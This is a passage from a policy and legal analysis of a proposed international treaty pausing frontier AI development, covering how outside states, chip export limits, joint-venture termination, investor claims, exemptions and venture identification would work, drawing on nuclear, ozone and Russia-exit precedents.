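Article 4 also required members to list products that contain the chemicals, such as refrigerators, and to ban imports of those products from non-member states. According to UNEP's list of decisions, the members then considered whether it was feasible to ban goods made with the chemicals but not containing them. They never introduced such a ban, largely because inspectors cannot tell from a finished circuit board which solvent cleaned it.

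Members of a pause treaty could block a chatbot that a company in an outside state offered online, because the chatbot is itself an AI service. They could not easily tell whether a drug or a piece of software was designed with a prohibited model, so an outside state could still earn money from such products.

The Montreal Protocol, which every UN member had joined by 2009, is the best evidence that trade limits can bring outsiders into a treaty. But the effect of the limits is hard to separate from that of money, because China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after the members had agreed in 1990 to create a fund to help developing countries with the cost of replacing ozone-depleting chemicals. The Protocol also lets members trade with an outside state that they find to be in full compliance, so a government can avoid the limits without joining.

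Trade limits may break an earlier commitment. World Trade Organization rules generally prohibit export bans between members, so if A banned chip exports to C, C could bring a trade dispute. A would probably rely on the exception for essential security interests.

### Nuclear supply and China's reactors in Pakistan

Under Article III of the NPT, members may supply nuclear material and specialised equipment to countries other than the recognised nuclear-weapon states only under international safeguards, meaning inspections and accounting. This let a state outside the treaty buy a reactor, accept inspections there and keep its other nuclear sites closed to inspectors. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which exporting countries formed after India's nuclear test in 1974, tightened the condition in 1992 to require most buyers to accept safeguards on all their nuclear activities. The group's guidelines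 are not legally binding, and they exempt supplies under agreements that an exporting government made before it accepted the stricter condition.

China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004. It had already built one reactor at Chashma in Pakistan and had agreed to build a second, which the other members accepted as an earlier commitment. It later agreed to build two more there. Pakistan does not accept safeguards on all its nuclear activities, but China maintained that a 2003 agreement with Pakistan covered the new reactors. The United States disagreed, and outsiders could not check the claim because the agreement's text is not public. The group did not stop the project.

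The two reactors began operating in 2016 and 2017. China has since built two larger ones near Karachi and started a fifth at Chashma. All of them are under IAEA safeguards, so the original NPT condition is still met, but the stricter one has had little effect on Pakistan.

The group also made an exception for India. In 2008, at the urging of the United States, it let its members sell India reactors and fuel although India had not joined the NPT and kept part of its nuclear programme closed to inspectors. Both countries obtained foreign reactors without joining, because each had a powerful supplier that wanted the sale.

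A termination duty would invite claims like China's. Governments might sign broad research agreements just before the treaty took effect and later argue that these covered new laboratories. If negotiators exempt any existing ventures, they should name each one, state the largest training run it is allowed, and publish the underlying agreements. The Security Council named the exempt projects in its North Korea resolution, which left less room for such claims.

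### What MIRI's draft would deny outside states

Barnett and Abeyta would go further than any of these treaties. Article I of their draft lets only members own or operate AI chips and factories that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. Requests to sell AI chips or chip-making equipment to outside states would face a "presumption of denial". Members would also need the agency's authorisation to sell other advanced chips to outsiders. The version on the book's site defines advanced chips as chips made with 28-nanometre technology or better, which would include many chips in phones and cars.

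Outside states could still rent AI chips in member countries, where inspectors would check how the chips were used. Barnett and Abeyta mention also banning these rentals, and access to AI models over the internet, if the members need stronger measures. The draft is not entirely consistent, since Article I reserves supervised AI activities for members, and renting chips to run a model is arguably one.

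The draft's ban on assisting prohibited research would apply even if the partners divided their work among countries. Barnett and Abeyta give the example of a company in one country that hires an employee in a second to operate chips in a third. Each member country would be responsible for its own part. If the chips were in a state that had not joined the treaty, only the countries of the company and the employee would have to act.

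A member could also become an outside state by withdrawing. Article XV of the treaty proposed in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* requires twelve months' notice, compared with 90 days in the Chemical Weapons Convention. During that year, the departing state must remove or permanently disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. Otherwise, a country could join, import chip factories from other members, and leave with the means to host the laboratories those members had closed.

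### How outside states could undermine the agreement

Barnett and Abeyta wrote in November 2025 that a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. They thought a pause by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, would probably last a couple of years before the next developer reached the same level. These estimates are rough, and Barnett and Abeyta add that nobody knows how far the leading systems are from superintelligence.

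In a post about countries that stay out of the agreement, the MIRI Technical Governance Team describes several ways these countries could weaken it without building superintelligence themselves. Members could secretly move research to an outside state, the problem a termination duty most directly addresses. A few leading researchers could take their skills to outside states. Companies in outside states could undercut competitors that had to pay for compliance, which would give companies elsewhere a reason to lobby against joining. Members would also have to pay to monitor outside states, which would burden small countries most while membership was low.

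Better training methods could eventually make up for a shortage of chips. Barnett and Abeyta cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, after a little over four years, an outside state could reach a capability that originally took 10^26 FLOP with only 10^24, which a thousand H100s can perform in about a month. The historical rate reflects the work of a large international field with plenty of chips, so an isolated country would probably progress more slowly. The MIRI Technical Governance Team expects such a country to need many years.

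### Whether pressure brings outsiders in

The proposal combines rewards with penalties. Countries that joined would get access to the members' computing clusters, and poorer ones would also get technical help and have part of their costs paid. Those that stayed out would face bans on importing their AI services, restrictions on supplies and, if necessary, economic sanctions. The draft also permits sabotage or force as a last resort.

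This plan has a reasonable chance of working because so few companies can make advanced chips. Barnett and Abeyta estimate that TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines needed to produce them. AI chips usually last a few years, so a country that could not buy replacements would fall steadily behind. If the members included the United States, China and their close allies, the MIRI Technical Governance Team thinks it would be "virtually impossible" for an outside country to make state-of-the-art AI hardware.

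The opposing argument is that countries cut off from a technology learn to build it themselves. Canada and the United States ended most nuclear cooperation with India after its 1974 test. India then slowly developed its own reactors, most of them small at first, and kept many of them closed to inspectors. The cut-off delayed India's nuclear power programme but reduced the influence of foreign suppliers.

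American controls on chip exports to China may be having a similar effect. Barnett and Abeyta acknowledge that China has "an emerging domestic supply chain" for AI chips. The controls gave Chinese companies more reason to buy from domestic suppliers, although the Chinese government was subsidising chip-making long before the United States tightened the controls in 2022.

The balance therefore depends mainly on which countries stay out of the treaty. If the United States and China both joined, the remaining countries would find it very hard to replace their chip suppliers, and pressure would probably lead most of them to join. If either stayed out, excluding it would probably speed up the rival industry the members feared. The hardest cases would be countries that already had many AI chips, because they could run prohibited training before shortages affected them.

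Even near-universal membership might not be enough. Countries that gave up ozone-damaging chemicals could buy substitutes and lost no military advantage. But a government that expected superintelligence to make it dominant might accept sanctions to build it, as North Korea did to keep its nuclear weapons. Barnett and Abeyta believe the world could not survive even one failure, so by their standard the record of the ozone and chemical weapons treaties is only partly reassuring.

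A termination duty should therefore leave members something to offer outside states. If A had to end all AI research with C, it would lose its influence there and its contact with researchers who might notice that C was preparing a large training run. If the duty covered only prohibited ventures, A could continue joint work on medicine or weather forecasting and make it conditional on C's restraint. The members could also copy the Montreal Protocol's exception and sell monitored chips to an outside state that accepted the training limits and inspections in writing. Governments that could not join for political reasons could then comply without building their own supply chain.

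## What termination requires and what the partners are owed

A state that orders its companies to end their joint ventures has to decide what counts as ending one. The partners could suspend the joint work, withdraw staff and money, sell a share, dissolve the company, or disable the chips and delete the model. Some of these steps would leave the research almost unchanged. The steps also depend on different governments, because a state can give orders to its own companies and citizens abroad, but it can seize chips and remove companies from the register only in its own territory.

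To illustrate the difference, suppose State A has joined the treaty and one of its companies owns 60% of a laboratory company in State B. A local company owns the other 40%. The laboratory has 10,000 H100 chips in B. Before the treaty it trained a model with 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and the partners now plan a successor of 10^25. At 40% of peak speed, the chips could repeat the first run in about twelve days and train the successor in a month. Barnett and Abeyta put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, so the laboratory's chips would have cost roughly $310 million.

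The existing model has 200 billion weights. At two bytes each, they make a 400-gigabyte file, which fits on a portable drive. A single server with eight H100s has enough memory to run it.

### Five ways to end the venture

State A can order its company to suspend its part in the work, and the company can probably use its majority on the board to halt the research. A suspension is quick to impose and easy to reverse, which suits a treaty that may later let work resume. But the chips, weights and staff stay where they are, and the local partner could finish the successor in only a month if it ignored the board.

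A can also forbid its company to send money, and can recall its nationals if its law covers them abroad. The company would still hold 60% of the shares, with their votes and right to profits, so the venture would still count as existing under a ban on "maintenance" like the one in the North Korea order.

An owner in this position can remain liable after losing control. Rockwool, a Danish insulation maker, kept its Russian subsidiary after 2022 but cut it off from the rest of the group, according to Realtid's *Fast i Ryssland*, a Swedish article that draws on Bloomberg reporting. In January 2026 the Russian state took over the four factories, and Rockwool wrote off €469 million. In August the subsidiary, under its new managers, sued Rockwool for 8.6 billion roubles. The subsidiary has since given 600 million roubles to the war effort, according to the news site iStories.

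A sale separates the seller from the laboratory more cleanly and changes the research least. The laboratory company owns the chips, the weights and the code, so they stay where they are when its shares are sold. The local partner's stake rises from 40% to 100%. State A has complied with the duty, and the laboratory is no longer an international joint venture because it no longer has partners from two states. If State B has joined the treaty, the treaty's general limit on training still applies, but if it has not, the laboratory can start the successor run the next day.

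The law of State B governs how the partners dissolve the joint venture company. A's company may not have enough votes to dissolve it alone. English law requires 75% for a voluntary winding-up and Chinese law requires two-thirds, though in Delaware a simple majority of the shares is normally enough once the board has agreed. If the local partner votes against dissolution, A's company has to persuade a court in B to order it, because State A cannot close the joint venture company on its own.

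A liquidator then collects the company's property, pays its creditors and divides what remains among the shareholders. Most property can go to only one shareholder, so if the local partner buys the chips, A's company gets cash instead. But the liquidator can give each shareholder a complete copy of the model, so the model could have two owners after dissolution instead of one. A liquidator told to delete the company's copy could not prove that no engineer had made another, since the file takes less than an hour to send over a one-gigabit connection.

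Disabling the assets does the most to stop the research, and it depends almost entirely on B, where the chips are. Before leaving, engineers from A might be able to erase the weights or lock the chips remotely, but this would damage the property of a company that another shareholder partly owns, which is probably a crime in B.

| Asset | After a sale to the local partner | After dissolution | What could limit its use |
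|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Stay in the laboratory | Go to whoever pays the liquidator | Inspection, removal or supervised destruction |
| Weights | Stay, and A's company may keep a copy | Either partner or both may have copies | Limits on the chips needed to train them further |
| Code | Stays, unless A's company only licensed it | Same as the weights | Bans on using the methods in it |
| Data | Stay, except for licensed collections | Partners can copy the data or collect much of it again | Privacy and licensing law, weakly |
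| Patents | Stay with the company | Go to a buyer | Little, because a patent publishes the method |
| Staff | Those from A leave and local staff stay | The local partner can hire them | Rules on restricted research |

Patents are also of limited use to the departing partner. A's company could threaten to enforce its own patents if the laboratory carried on, but B decides what those patents are worth in B. In March 2022, Russia set compensation at zero for patent owners from "unfriendly" countries whose inventions it authorised others to use.

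Under Barnett and Abeyta's draft, owners may not destroy chips without supervision, and broken or surplus chips count as working until the Coalition Technical Body, the agency that would run the agreement, has certified their destruction. Otherwise an owner could report chips as scrap and sell them. Any transfer needs 14 days' notice and the agency's approval, so a liquidator could not simply auction the laboratory's chips. But the draft does not require owners to destroy their chips. A large data centre can stay where it is, in private hands, and run old models under inspection.

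No such procedure exists for weights. The draft lets people keep using models from before the agreement, partly because developers have already published many of them and nobody can recall the copies. All further training of these models counts as post-training and falls under the 10^23 FLOP limit. The laboratory's 10,000 chips could reach that limit in seven hours, while an eight-chip server, small enough to stay outside the draft's monitoring, would need about a year. So the agency would gain much more by controlling the chips than by trying to track down every copy of the weights.

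### What happened when foreign owners left Russia

Corporate exits from Russia after its invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 are useful evidence about sales under pressure. Most of the companies left because of public criticism, sanctions or the risks of staying, not because their own governments ordered them to sell. But the Russian government wanted the businesses to continue, as an outside state probably would with a joint AI laboratory.

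Most of the large foreign companies that left Russia sold their operations instead of closing them. The consulting firm Kept examined more than 300 large companies from countries that Russia calls unfriendly and found that 183 had left by the end of 2024, according to The Kyiv Independent's *62% of foreign companies from 'unfriendly' states exit Russia amid war*. Of these, 103 sold to Russian businesses, 40 sold to local managers, and 17 withdrew from joint ventures with Russian partners. Only 14, or about 8%, shut down or suspended operations.

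A much wider count by KSE Institute (2026), part of the Kyiv School of Economics, includes small companies and those from friendly countries. By July 2026, only 13.1% of the companies had left completely, 31.9% had suspended activity or announced a withdrawal, and 55.0% remained. Many governments, if they had been reporting to a treaty body, would presumably have been tempted to count the 31.9% as a success.

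Since October 2024, a seller leaving Russia has had to accept a discount of at least 60% from the appraised market value and make a "voluntary" contribution of 35% of that value to the state, according to Linklaters' *Leaving Russia*. If B copied these rules and an appraiser valued the 60% share in the laboratory at $200 million, the price could be no higher than $80 million. The contribution would be $70 million, and if it came out of the price, A's company would keep $10 million. Library of Congress' *Russia* (2024) describes the contribution as 35% of the sale amount instead, which would leave $52 million. The $10 million figure follows Linklaters, which summarised the decision after its publication.

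The seller may not be able to take even the sale proceeds out of Russia, because Russia holds them in restricted "type C" accounts, according to Russia.Post. The American laser company IPG Photonics sold its Russian business in 2024 for $51.1 million, although the business had $74 million in cash, according to Realtid. A refrigerator maker's adviser told Bloomberg that there were only about half a dozen realistic buyers, since a buyer needs the Kremlin's approval and must not be under sanctions in the seller's country.

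These terms favoured well-connected buyers. The Arnest Group, whose owner is reportedly close to a deputy prime minister, bought the Russian assets of Heineken, Unilever and the can maker Ball with about $1 billion in financing from state banks, according to Russia Matters. In an outside state, a termination duty could likewise lead a foreign owner with some reason for caution to sell its laboratory at a low price to a company that the host government favours.

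How well the business then does depends on what it still needs from the former owner. IntelliNews' *Former foreign companies in Russia lag economy despite ownership transfers* (2026) reports on a study in which the Russian news outlet The Bell examined 92 former foreign subsidiaries. Their profits fell by a fifth, and their total revenue was about the same in 2025 as in 2021, although prices had risen by 50%. Restaurants and shops nearly doubled their revenue, and cigarette makers that kept their brands also grew. The carmakers could not replace foreign components, and their revenue fell from 511.5 billion roubles to 35.1 billion.

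The laboratory would probably carry on at first, as the restaurants did, because it could complete the successor in a month with the chips and engineers it already had. It would probably fall behind like the car factories only years later, if the treaty's members refused to replace the chips. Selling the share therefore does little about the training run that A is worried about now.

Sellers also kept options to buy back their stakes. Renault sold its 67.69% stake in the carmaker AvtoVAZ to a Russian research institute, with an option to buy it back at certain times during the next six years (Renault Group, 2022). The price was reportedly one rouble (Euronews, 2022). If A's company sold its share with a similar option, it would keep an interest in the laboratory's success. A termination duty should forbid such options, or suspend them until the treaty's members allow the research to resume.

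Host governments can cancel options too. In August 2026 President Putin signed a law that lets a Russian court end a former owner's right to buy back its shares, according to ПРАЙМ's *Путин подписал закон об отказе в выкупе акций иностранцам* (2026). One condition concerns the deal, such as a buy-back price at least 25% away from the market price. Another concerns the investor's behaviour, and a public statement that it was stopping work in Russia can meet it. Under a similar law in B, A's company could lose its option merely by announcing that it was obeying the treaty.

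Some exits may not have happened. The Russian investigative site Important Stories found that some Western companies' Russian branches had new owners registered in the United Arab Emirates, Turkey, Kazakhstan or China, and Re: Russia notes that nobody knows who the real owners are. Even after a sale is completed, prosecutors may demand more money from the buyer, and buyers who expect this will offer less. The Moscow Times' *Russian Authorities Review Foreign Company Exit Deals* (2026) reports that in 2026 prosecutors demanded another 414.5 million roubles from the company that had bought the packaging maker Amcor's Russian plants in 2022.

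### Claims under the contract

If A's company stops paying for the laboratory, the local partner will probably sue it for breaking the joint venture agreement. The treaty itself is no defence. The company needs a national law that forbids it to continue, so it has no defence if it leaves early as a gesture of goodwill.

Even then, much depends on which country's law governs the contract. Under English law, which the parties to many international contracts choose, a court will not normally enforce a promise to do something that is illegal in the country where it must be done. In *Ralli Brothers* (1920), Spain had capped freight charges for jute, and the Court of Appeal refused to make the charterers pay more than the cap in Barcelona. But in *Kleinwort* (1939), an English court held a Hungarian company to its promise to repay money in London, although Hungarian law forbade it to pay. A's company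 would therefore have a good defence if it had promised to supply computing from A, but a poor one if it had promised to pay money in B.

English law also ends a contract by "frustration" when an unexpected event makes performance illegal, impossible or radically different from what the parties agreed. In 1914 contractors promised the Metropolitan Water Board that they would build a reservoir near London within six years. In 1916 the government ordered them to stop so it could use their workers and equipment for the war. The House of Lords held in 1918 that the contract was over. The ban might be lifted, but the delay was likely to be so long that the resumed work would amount to a different contract.

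A pause with no fixed end could also frustrate the partners' agreement, ending it even if they wanted only to suspend it. The agreement should therefore state what happens to the weights, chips and shares during a pause. Frustration is harder to argue if the parties could foresee the event, so partners who sign while governments are negotiating a pause treaty will struggle to claim that the treaty frustrated their agreement.

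Many contracts replace these rules with a force majeure clause, which lists events that excuse a party from performing, often including "acts of government." A state-owned partner can sometimes rely on its own government's act. In *Czarnikow v Rolimpex* (1978), a Polish state trading company failed to deliver sugar because Poland had banned exports. The House of Lords accepted the excuse because the company was legally separate from the government. A ministry that had itself signed the laboratory agreement would have a much weaker argument.

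All three defences protect the partner that leaves, but none compensates the local company, which has lost its main source of money through no fault of its own. If a treaty left the company with nothing, it would have a strong reason to keep the chips running.

### Claims under investment treaties

If both states have joined the treaty and B closes the laboratory, A's company may instead have a claim against B under an investment treaty. About 2,500 investment treaties are in force, most of them between two states. They typically let a foreign investor take the host state to arbitration for unfair treatment or for expropriation, which means taking property or destroying its value. The local partner could not use such a treaty against A, because its investment is in B. The state that closes the laboratory therefore bears most of the risk, and a state that only orders its company home bears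 very little.

One award concerns a joint venture closed for reasons of international security. The venture, Future Bank, opened in Bahrain in 2004. The Bahraini bank Ahli United owned 34% of it, and two Iranian banks, Melli and Saderat, owned 66%, according to The National Law Review. In April 2015 Bahrain's central bank took control of the premises with help from the interior ministry's security staff, and in December 2016 it decided to liquidate the bank. The Iranian shareholders brought a claim under a treaty between Iran and Bahrain.

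Bahrain replied that the bank had broken sanctions and money-laundering rules. The tribunal found some violations, but not serious or widespread enough to defeat the claim, according to IISD's *Bahrain found liable for indirect expropriation*. It treated only the UN Security Council's sanctions as fundamental rules of international law, and regarded American and European sanctions as political measures of particular states. Similarly, if B showed that the laboratory had planned a run prohibited by a pause treaty, an investor from a state outside the treaty could answer that the prohibition was only a policy of B and its allies.

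The tribunal accepted that a state may regulate in the public interest without paying compensation, and that specialist regulators deserve some deference, but it did not believe that Bahrain's central bank had acted in good faith. Bahraini law required a thorough review before such a takeover, but Bahrain could produce only the minutes of one meeting, and only after the tribunal ordered it to. The takeover came a few weeks after Iran reached a nuclear agreement that Saudi Arabia strongly opposed, and Bahrain put an Iranian insurance company into administration on the same day.

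In November 2021 the tribunal awarded the Iranian banks €243 million plus interest. *Iranian banks win court battle against Bahrain in The Hague* (2025), from Iran's state news agency IRNA, reports that the Court of Appeal in The Hague upheld the award. It gives the amount as €214 million, without explaining the difference.

In *Philip Morris v. Uruguay* (2016), by contrast, the state won. Uruguay had limited each cigarette brand to a single variety and required health warnings to cover 80% of the packet. Philip Morris claimed expropriation and unfair treatment. The tribunal rejected both claims and ordered the company to pay $7 million towards Uruguay's costs. It held that Uruguay was protecting public health in good faith, and it took account of Uruguay's duties under an international tobacco control treaty. The case only partly helps State B, because Philip Morris could still sell cigarettes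 in Uruguay, whereas A's company would lose its whole laboratory.

Together, the awards suggest that B should prepare a written technical finding before it acts, let the partners reply, and also close a purely local laboratory with the same plans. If B closes only the laboratory with foreign owners, or acts the week after a quarrel with A, a tribunal may well conclude that safety was a pretext. B should also check what its officials promised the investor when inviting it in, since tribunals often consider breaking a specific promise to be unfair treatment.

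If B loses, the amount it owes depends on how the tribunal values the laboratory. A profitable business is usually valued by the income it can expect to earn. The Future Bank tribunal considered this method too speculative because the bank's violations and dependence on Iranian customers put its future income at risk, so it used the value of the bank's assets minus its debts. An AI laboratory whose growth depended on a prohibited training run would be open to the same objection. Its chips alone might still bring A's company about $190 million, which is 60% of their cost, less depreciation. B could reduce this amount by letting the owners keep the chips for permitted work. For chips in the United States, Barnett and Abeyta suggest that the government could use its constitutional power to take private property, which requires fair payment.

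States that join the treaty could agree among themselves that closing a venture under the termination duty does not breach their investment treaties, and that their investors may not claim otherwise. That agreement could not take away the rights of investors from states that have not joined, which raises the conflict between treaties described earlier.

B also could not defend itself by citing its own legislation, because Article 27 of the Vienna Convention rules this out. Otherwise, a state could escape any treaty obligation by passing a statute. The same rule applies to the pause treaty. If B's constitution protected the shareholders so strongly that its courts blocked the closure, B would still be in breach towards the treaty's other members. B should therefore change its law, or find the money for compensation, before it joins.

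### Deadlines and existing contracts

These steps need different deadlines. Engineers can stop a training run in minutes, but a sale may take a year or more, as it did when the Greek refrigerator maker Frigoglass left Russia. A 120-day deadline for everything would allow four months of unnecessary training and then force owners to sell at whatever price the few available buyers offered.

It would be better to stop training above the limit on the day the duty begins, and to forbid the partners from then on to move chips, copy weights or invest more. They could have a few weeks to give the agency a list of chips, copies of the weights and staff. The 120 days could then apply to ending the joint work and separating the computer systems. The separation will take some effort. According to an LSE discussion of Carlsberg's exit from Russia, disentangling back-office functions and IT was harder than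 withdrawing the brands. A year seems reasonable for the sale or dissolution, provided inspectors have access throughout.

The treaty should also say that a sale to the local partner counts as termination only if the buyer accepts the training limit and inspection. If B is an outside state and the buyer refuses, A's company must either sell to someone who will complete the run or keep shares in a prohibited venture. If A's company owns a majority, it can try to block the run, and the agency could allow it to keep the shares for a limited time for that purpose alone.

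Exempting contracts signed before the treaty would spare most of the ventures the duty is meant to end. But the partners need to keep paying wages, rent and security guards while they close the venture, so the treaty could permit contracts that support the closure and end the rest. Governments could also require new research agreements to state who holds the model weights and who bears the loss if a pause begins.

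Some ventures may not need to close. If the partners gave up the successor model and sold access to their existing one from a monitored data centre, the venture would fall outside the definition proposed earlier, which covers only work above the limit and banned research. Allowing this would avoid most of the claims described above, but it would also keep the partners, chips and engineers together, ready to resume if B withdrew from the treaty. That risk seems acceptable in a member state with inspectors on site, but much less so in a state outside the treaty.

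### Exemptions and who grants them

Barnett and Abeyta would let the Coalition Technical Body authorise "carveouts" for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other work that its director-general considers safe. These could include supervised runs above the Strict Threshold. The United States and China, the first members of the agreement's Executive Council, could each veto a decision.

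National approval would be faster, but each government would judge ventures that profit its own companies and ministries. The double veto makes leniency less likely, but either country could use it to block a medical project because it disliked one of the partners. The two might also trade approvals for each other's favoured ventures. Publishing the reasons for each decision would make such bargains harder to hide. The treaty should also bar a venture from training above the limit while its application is pending.

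Medicine is too broad a category to exempt. A model that reads X-rays and a model that designs proteins are both medical, but the second might also help someone design a toxin. This is presumably why the US outbound investment rule sets a lower threshold for biological data.

"Safety research" is harder still, because the same work can make a model both safer and more capable. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI in San Francisco and DeepMind in London published a method for training AI systems from human judgements of their behaviour. They presented it partly as a way to make systems follow human intentions, so an exemption for safety research would almost certainly have covered their collaboration. OpenAI later used a version of the method to turn language models into ChatGPT, and the commercial race that followed did much to prompt the pause treaties.

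An exemption should therefore cover a named project rather than a whole field. Besides limiting the largest run, it could specify which methods the partners may use and where the weights must stay, and it could expire after a year unless the agency renews it. Barnett and Abeyta propose a list of approved techniques for every run above 10^22 FLOP, which would let inspectors reject a novel training method regardless of what its developers call it.

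### Would ending joint work make AI less safe?

Critics of a termination duty can argue that joint laboratories let rival countries see each other's work. If American and Chinese engineers train a model together, each side knows the methods, the problems and roughly how fast the other can work. The engineers can also warn each other when a model behaves dangerously. Once the venture ends, each government has to rely on inspectors and spies, and may assume the worst.

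In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a whole system built on this idea, with a Multinational AGI Consortium as the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Countries would support it together and share the benefits, so they would have less reason to race. Miotti went on to co-write the compute cap treaty described earlier.

Barnett and Abeyta reject a joint global project for now because they think nobody, including an international body, yet knows how to make a superintelligence safe. They do list a globally monitored project among the possible conditions for lifting the restrictions.

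Partners in a joint laboratory also see only the shared project, and each can take what it learns there to a secret one. An exempt joint venture would give a government excellent cover for prohibited research, because it comes with chips, visiting experts and official approval.

Inspection can replace part of what the partners would lose. Under Barnett and Abeyta's draft, American and Chinese inspectors must be present at the data centre and approve in writing any run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, wherever it takes place. They would see the code and the data but could not take data away. This would cover far more laboratories than any joint venture could. But inspectors know less than colleagues do and are less likely to hear in casual conversation that somebody has been asked to work on something else.

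The objection is much weaker against a duty limited to large training runs and banned methods, because partners could still test existing models together. Testing a model's behavior does not require changing its weights, and inspectors can check whether a project is changing weights much more easily than they can judge whether its purpose is safety. An exemption for joint testing, at monitored sites and without further training, would keep most of the useful contact between rival laboratories and give them little opportunity to hide banned work.

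## How joint ventures would be identified

Before ordering a partner out of a joint venture, a regulator must find that somebody is training or plans to train a model above the treaty's limit, or is carrying out banned research. It must also find that independent partners from at least two states share the work. Inspecting a data centre can help with the first finding but not the second, because the chips behave the same way whether they serve one company or four partners. A shareholder list names the partners but does not show what they are training.

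| Source | Who holds it | Evidence of large-scale research | Evidence that partners share it |
|---|---|---|---|
| State declarations | Governments, the treaty's agency | Good if honest | Only if the form asks for partners |
| Company registers | Registries, tax offices, banks | Almost none | Good for jointly owned companies |
| Investment notifications | Economic and security ministries | Some | Good for new investments |
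| Grant and university records | Funders, universities | Some, from computing budgets | Good for academic partners |
| Joint publications | Public databases | Weak | Weak |
| Cloud customer records | Cloud companies | Good | Mixed |
| Chip tracking and inspection | Chip makers, data centres, the agency | Good for large clusters | Weak |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Staff, suppliers | Good but patchy | Good but patchy |

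### What governments declare

Under Barnett and Abeyta's draft, each member has 120 days to give the agency a register of every chip cluster larger than 16 H100s, and must update it at least every 90 days. The register lists the chips' location, type, number and serial numbers, and how they are connected, but it does not have to name the owner or the customers. The reports that members file before training runs above 10^22 FLOP do not have to name the partners either.

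The agency may ask for more documents about a run, so it could probably demand a list of partners without any change to the treaty. Asking for the list on the form would be simpler. Members could declare each partner's name, nationality and contribution, the planned total for the model, and who will receive the weights.

A declaration leaves out whatever a government does not know or wants to hide. It is still useful because inspectors can compare it with other records. A false entry is itself a breach, and inspectors can prove it without establishing what the laboratory was training. Checking a declaration may take years. Syria declared its chemical weapons in 2013, and the OPCW spent more than a decade asking about the gaps.

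### Owners, investors and funders

Company registers can help identify jointly owned laboratories, but they miss partners who work under a contract. They may also name a nominee instead of the real owner, as the UN Panel of Experts found with North Korean businesses. Many countries therefore keep a second register of the people who ultimately own or control each company. Britain's normally covers anyone with more than 25% of the shares or votes, so a laboratory with four equal owners might list none of them.

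Registers of company owners have become harder to access in some places. In 2022 the European Court of Justice struck down a rule that opened them to the general public, because it interfered too much with the owners' privacy. In March 2025 the US Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting their owners to it. A treaty agency would therefore need its own right of access.

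Investment notifications can reveal a venture earlier, sometimes before it begins work. Those filed under the US outbound rule must describe what the venture plans to develop, so they are among the few records that bear on both findings. Britain requires buyers to get approval before they take more than 25% of a company in certain areas of AI. But partners who pool staff and chips under a contract may buy no shares, and governments usually keep the notifications confidential. Unless the treaty requires the investor's government and the host government to share what they learn, either may know about a laboratory that the other has never heard of.

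Public funders know who applied for a grant, who received it and how much of the budget was for computing. American universities must report foreign gifts and contracts worth $250,000 or more in a year. In 2020 the US Education Department said its investigations had led universities to disclose about $6.5 billion they had not reported, so records can be incomplete even when the law requires reporting.

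University records would probably reveal more about joint ventures in China than in the United States. According to Caixin's *AI论文跨机构合作占比六成 国际跨机构合作占29.9%* (2026), Chinese AI research still relies mainly on universities and public institutes, while American companies take part in a wider range of research. University records in both countries leave out laboratories that two companies fund themselves.

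### What joint publications show

Publications are the easiest evidence to collect, because databases list each paper's authors and where they work. *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026) uses 496,577 papers from leading AI conferences and journals, published between 1990 and 2021. By 2020, nearly half had authors in more than one country. A growing share of American papers had Chinese co-authors, while the share of Chinese papers with American co-authors had fallen slightly since 2017. Both trends can occur together if China's total output grows faster than America's.

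Other counts are lower. The report Caixin covered gives 29.9% for collaboration between institutions in different countries in the first quarter of 2026. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) puts the peak at 36.3%, between 2015 and 2019. The choice of journals probably explains part of the difference, and the unit of counting can matter as much. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons* also counts pairs of authors. If one of a paper's ten authors works abroad, the whole paper counts as international, but only nine of its 45 pairs of authors (20%) are international. Pairs with one author in China and one in the United States were the most common, at about 12.4%.

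Researchers in the US and China co-wrote more than 46,000 AI papers in a decade, more than any other pair of countries, according to a count by Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory cited in The National's *How US and China collaborate on AI despite rivalry* (2025). That is about 4,600 papers a year, far too many for inspectors to investigate one by one.

Large countries will share many papers even if their researchers choose partners at random. To correct for this, *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (2026) compares the network of collaboration between countries in almost two million AI papers with randomised versions of it, to find the links that chance would not explain. For 2017 to 2021, the United States had such links with 46 countries and China with 17, mostly neighbours and allies. An agency could use this method to see where unusual partnerships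 were growing, though only between countries and not between laboratories.

The usefulness of these data would also depend on which countries joined the treaty. *The Impact of International Collaborations with Highly Publishing Countries in Computer Science* (2025) found that China, the United States or an EU country took part in 90.15% of international collaborations in computer science. If all of these countries joined, at least one member could question a partner in about nine out of ten collaborations, as long as the partners had published something.

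### North Korean scientists and their co-authors

Researchers have already used publications to look for cooperation that sanctions might forbid. In *North Korea's International Scientific Collaborations*, Pollack and LaFoy (2018) used a dataset of papers that North Korean and foreign scientists wrote together between 1958 and April 2018. China was by far the most common partner, followed by Germany. On a first evaluation, at least 100 papers had some identifiable military or dual-use significance, including papers on uranium purification, image analysis and cybersecurity.

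Deciding which papers belong on such a list takes judgement. Michigan Public's *Open Scientific Collaboration May Be Helping North Korea Cheat Nuclear Sanctions* (2018) included the view that some of the research was meant to improve the lives of poor North Koreans. It also mentioned a study of the volcano Mount Paektu by North Korean and Western geologists, which seems harmless.

A later study, 38 North's *North Korea's International Network for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), looked at AI in particular. The analyst Hyuk Kim searched the Scopus database for about 800 technical terms taken from North Korean standards and the index of an AI textbook. He found 161 North Korean papers from 2017 to 2023, which ranked the country 145th of 160. The co-authors came from 45 universities and institutes in at least 12 countries, and Chinese institutions took part in roughly 70 of the papers.

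Kim had to correct errors in the data, including South Korean institutions that the database had classed as North Korean. Some of his search terms covered ordinary statistics, so not every paper was about AI. Many of the papers written with researchers from countries other than China had little to do with AI, or listed the North Koreans only nominally, for example in a summary of an event they had attended.

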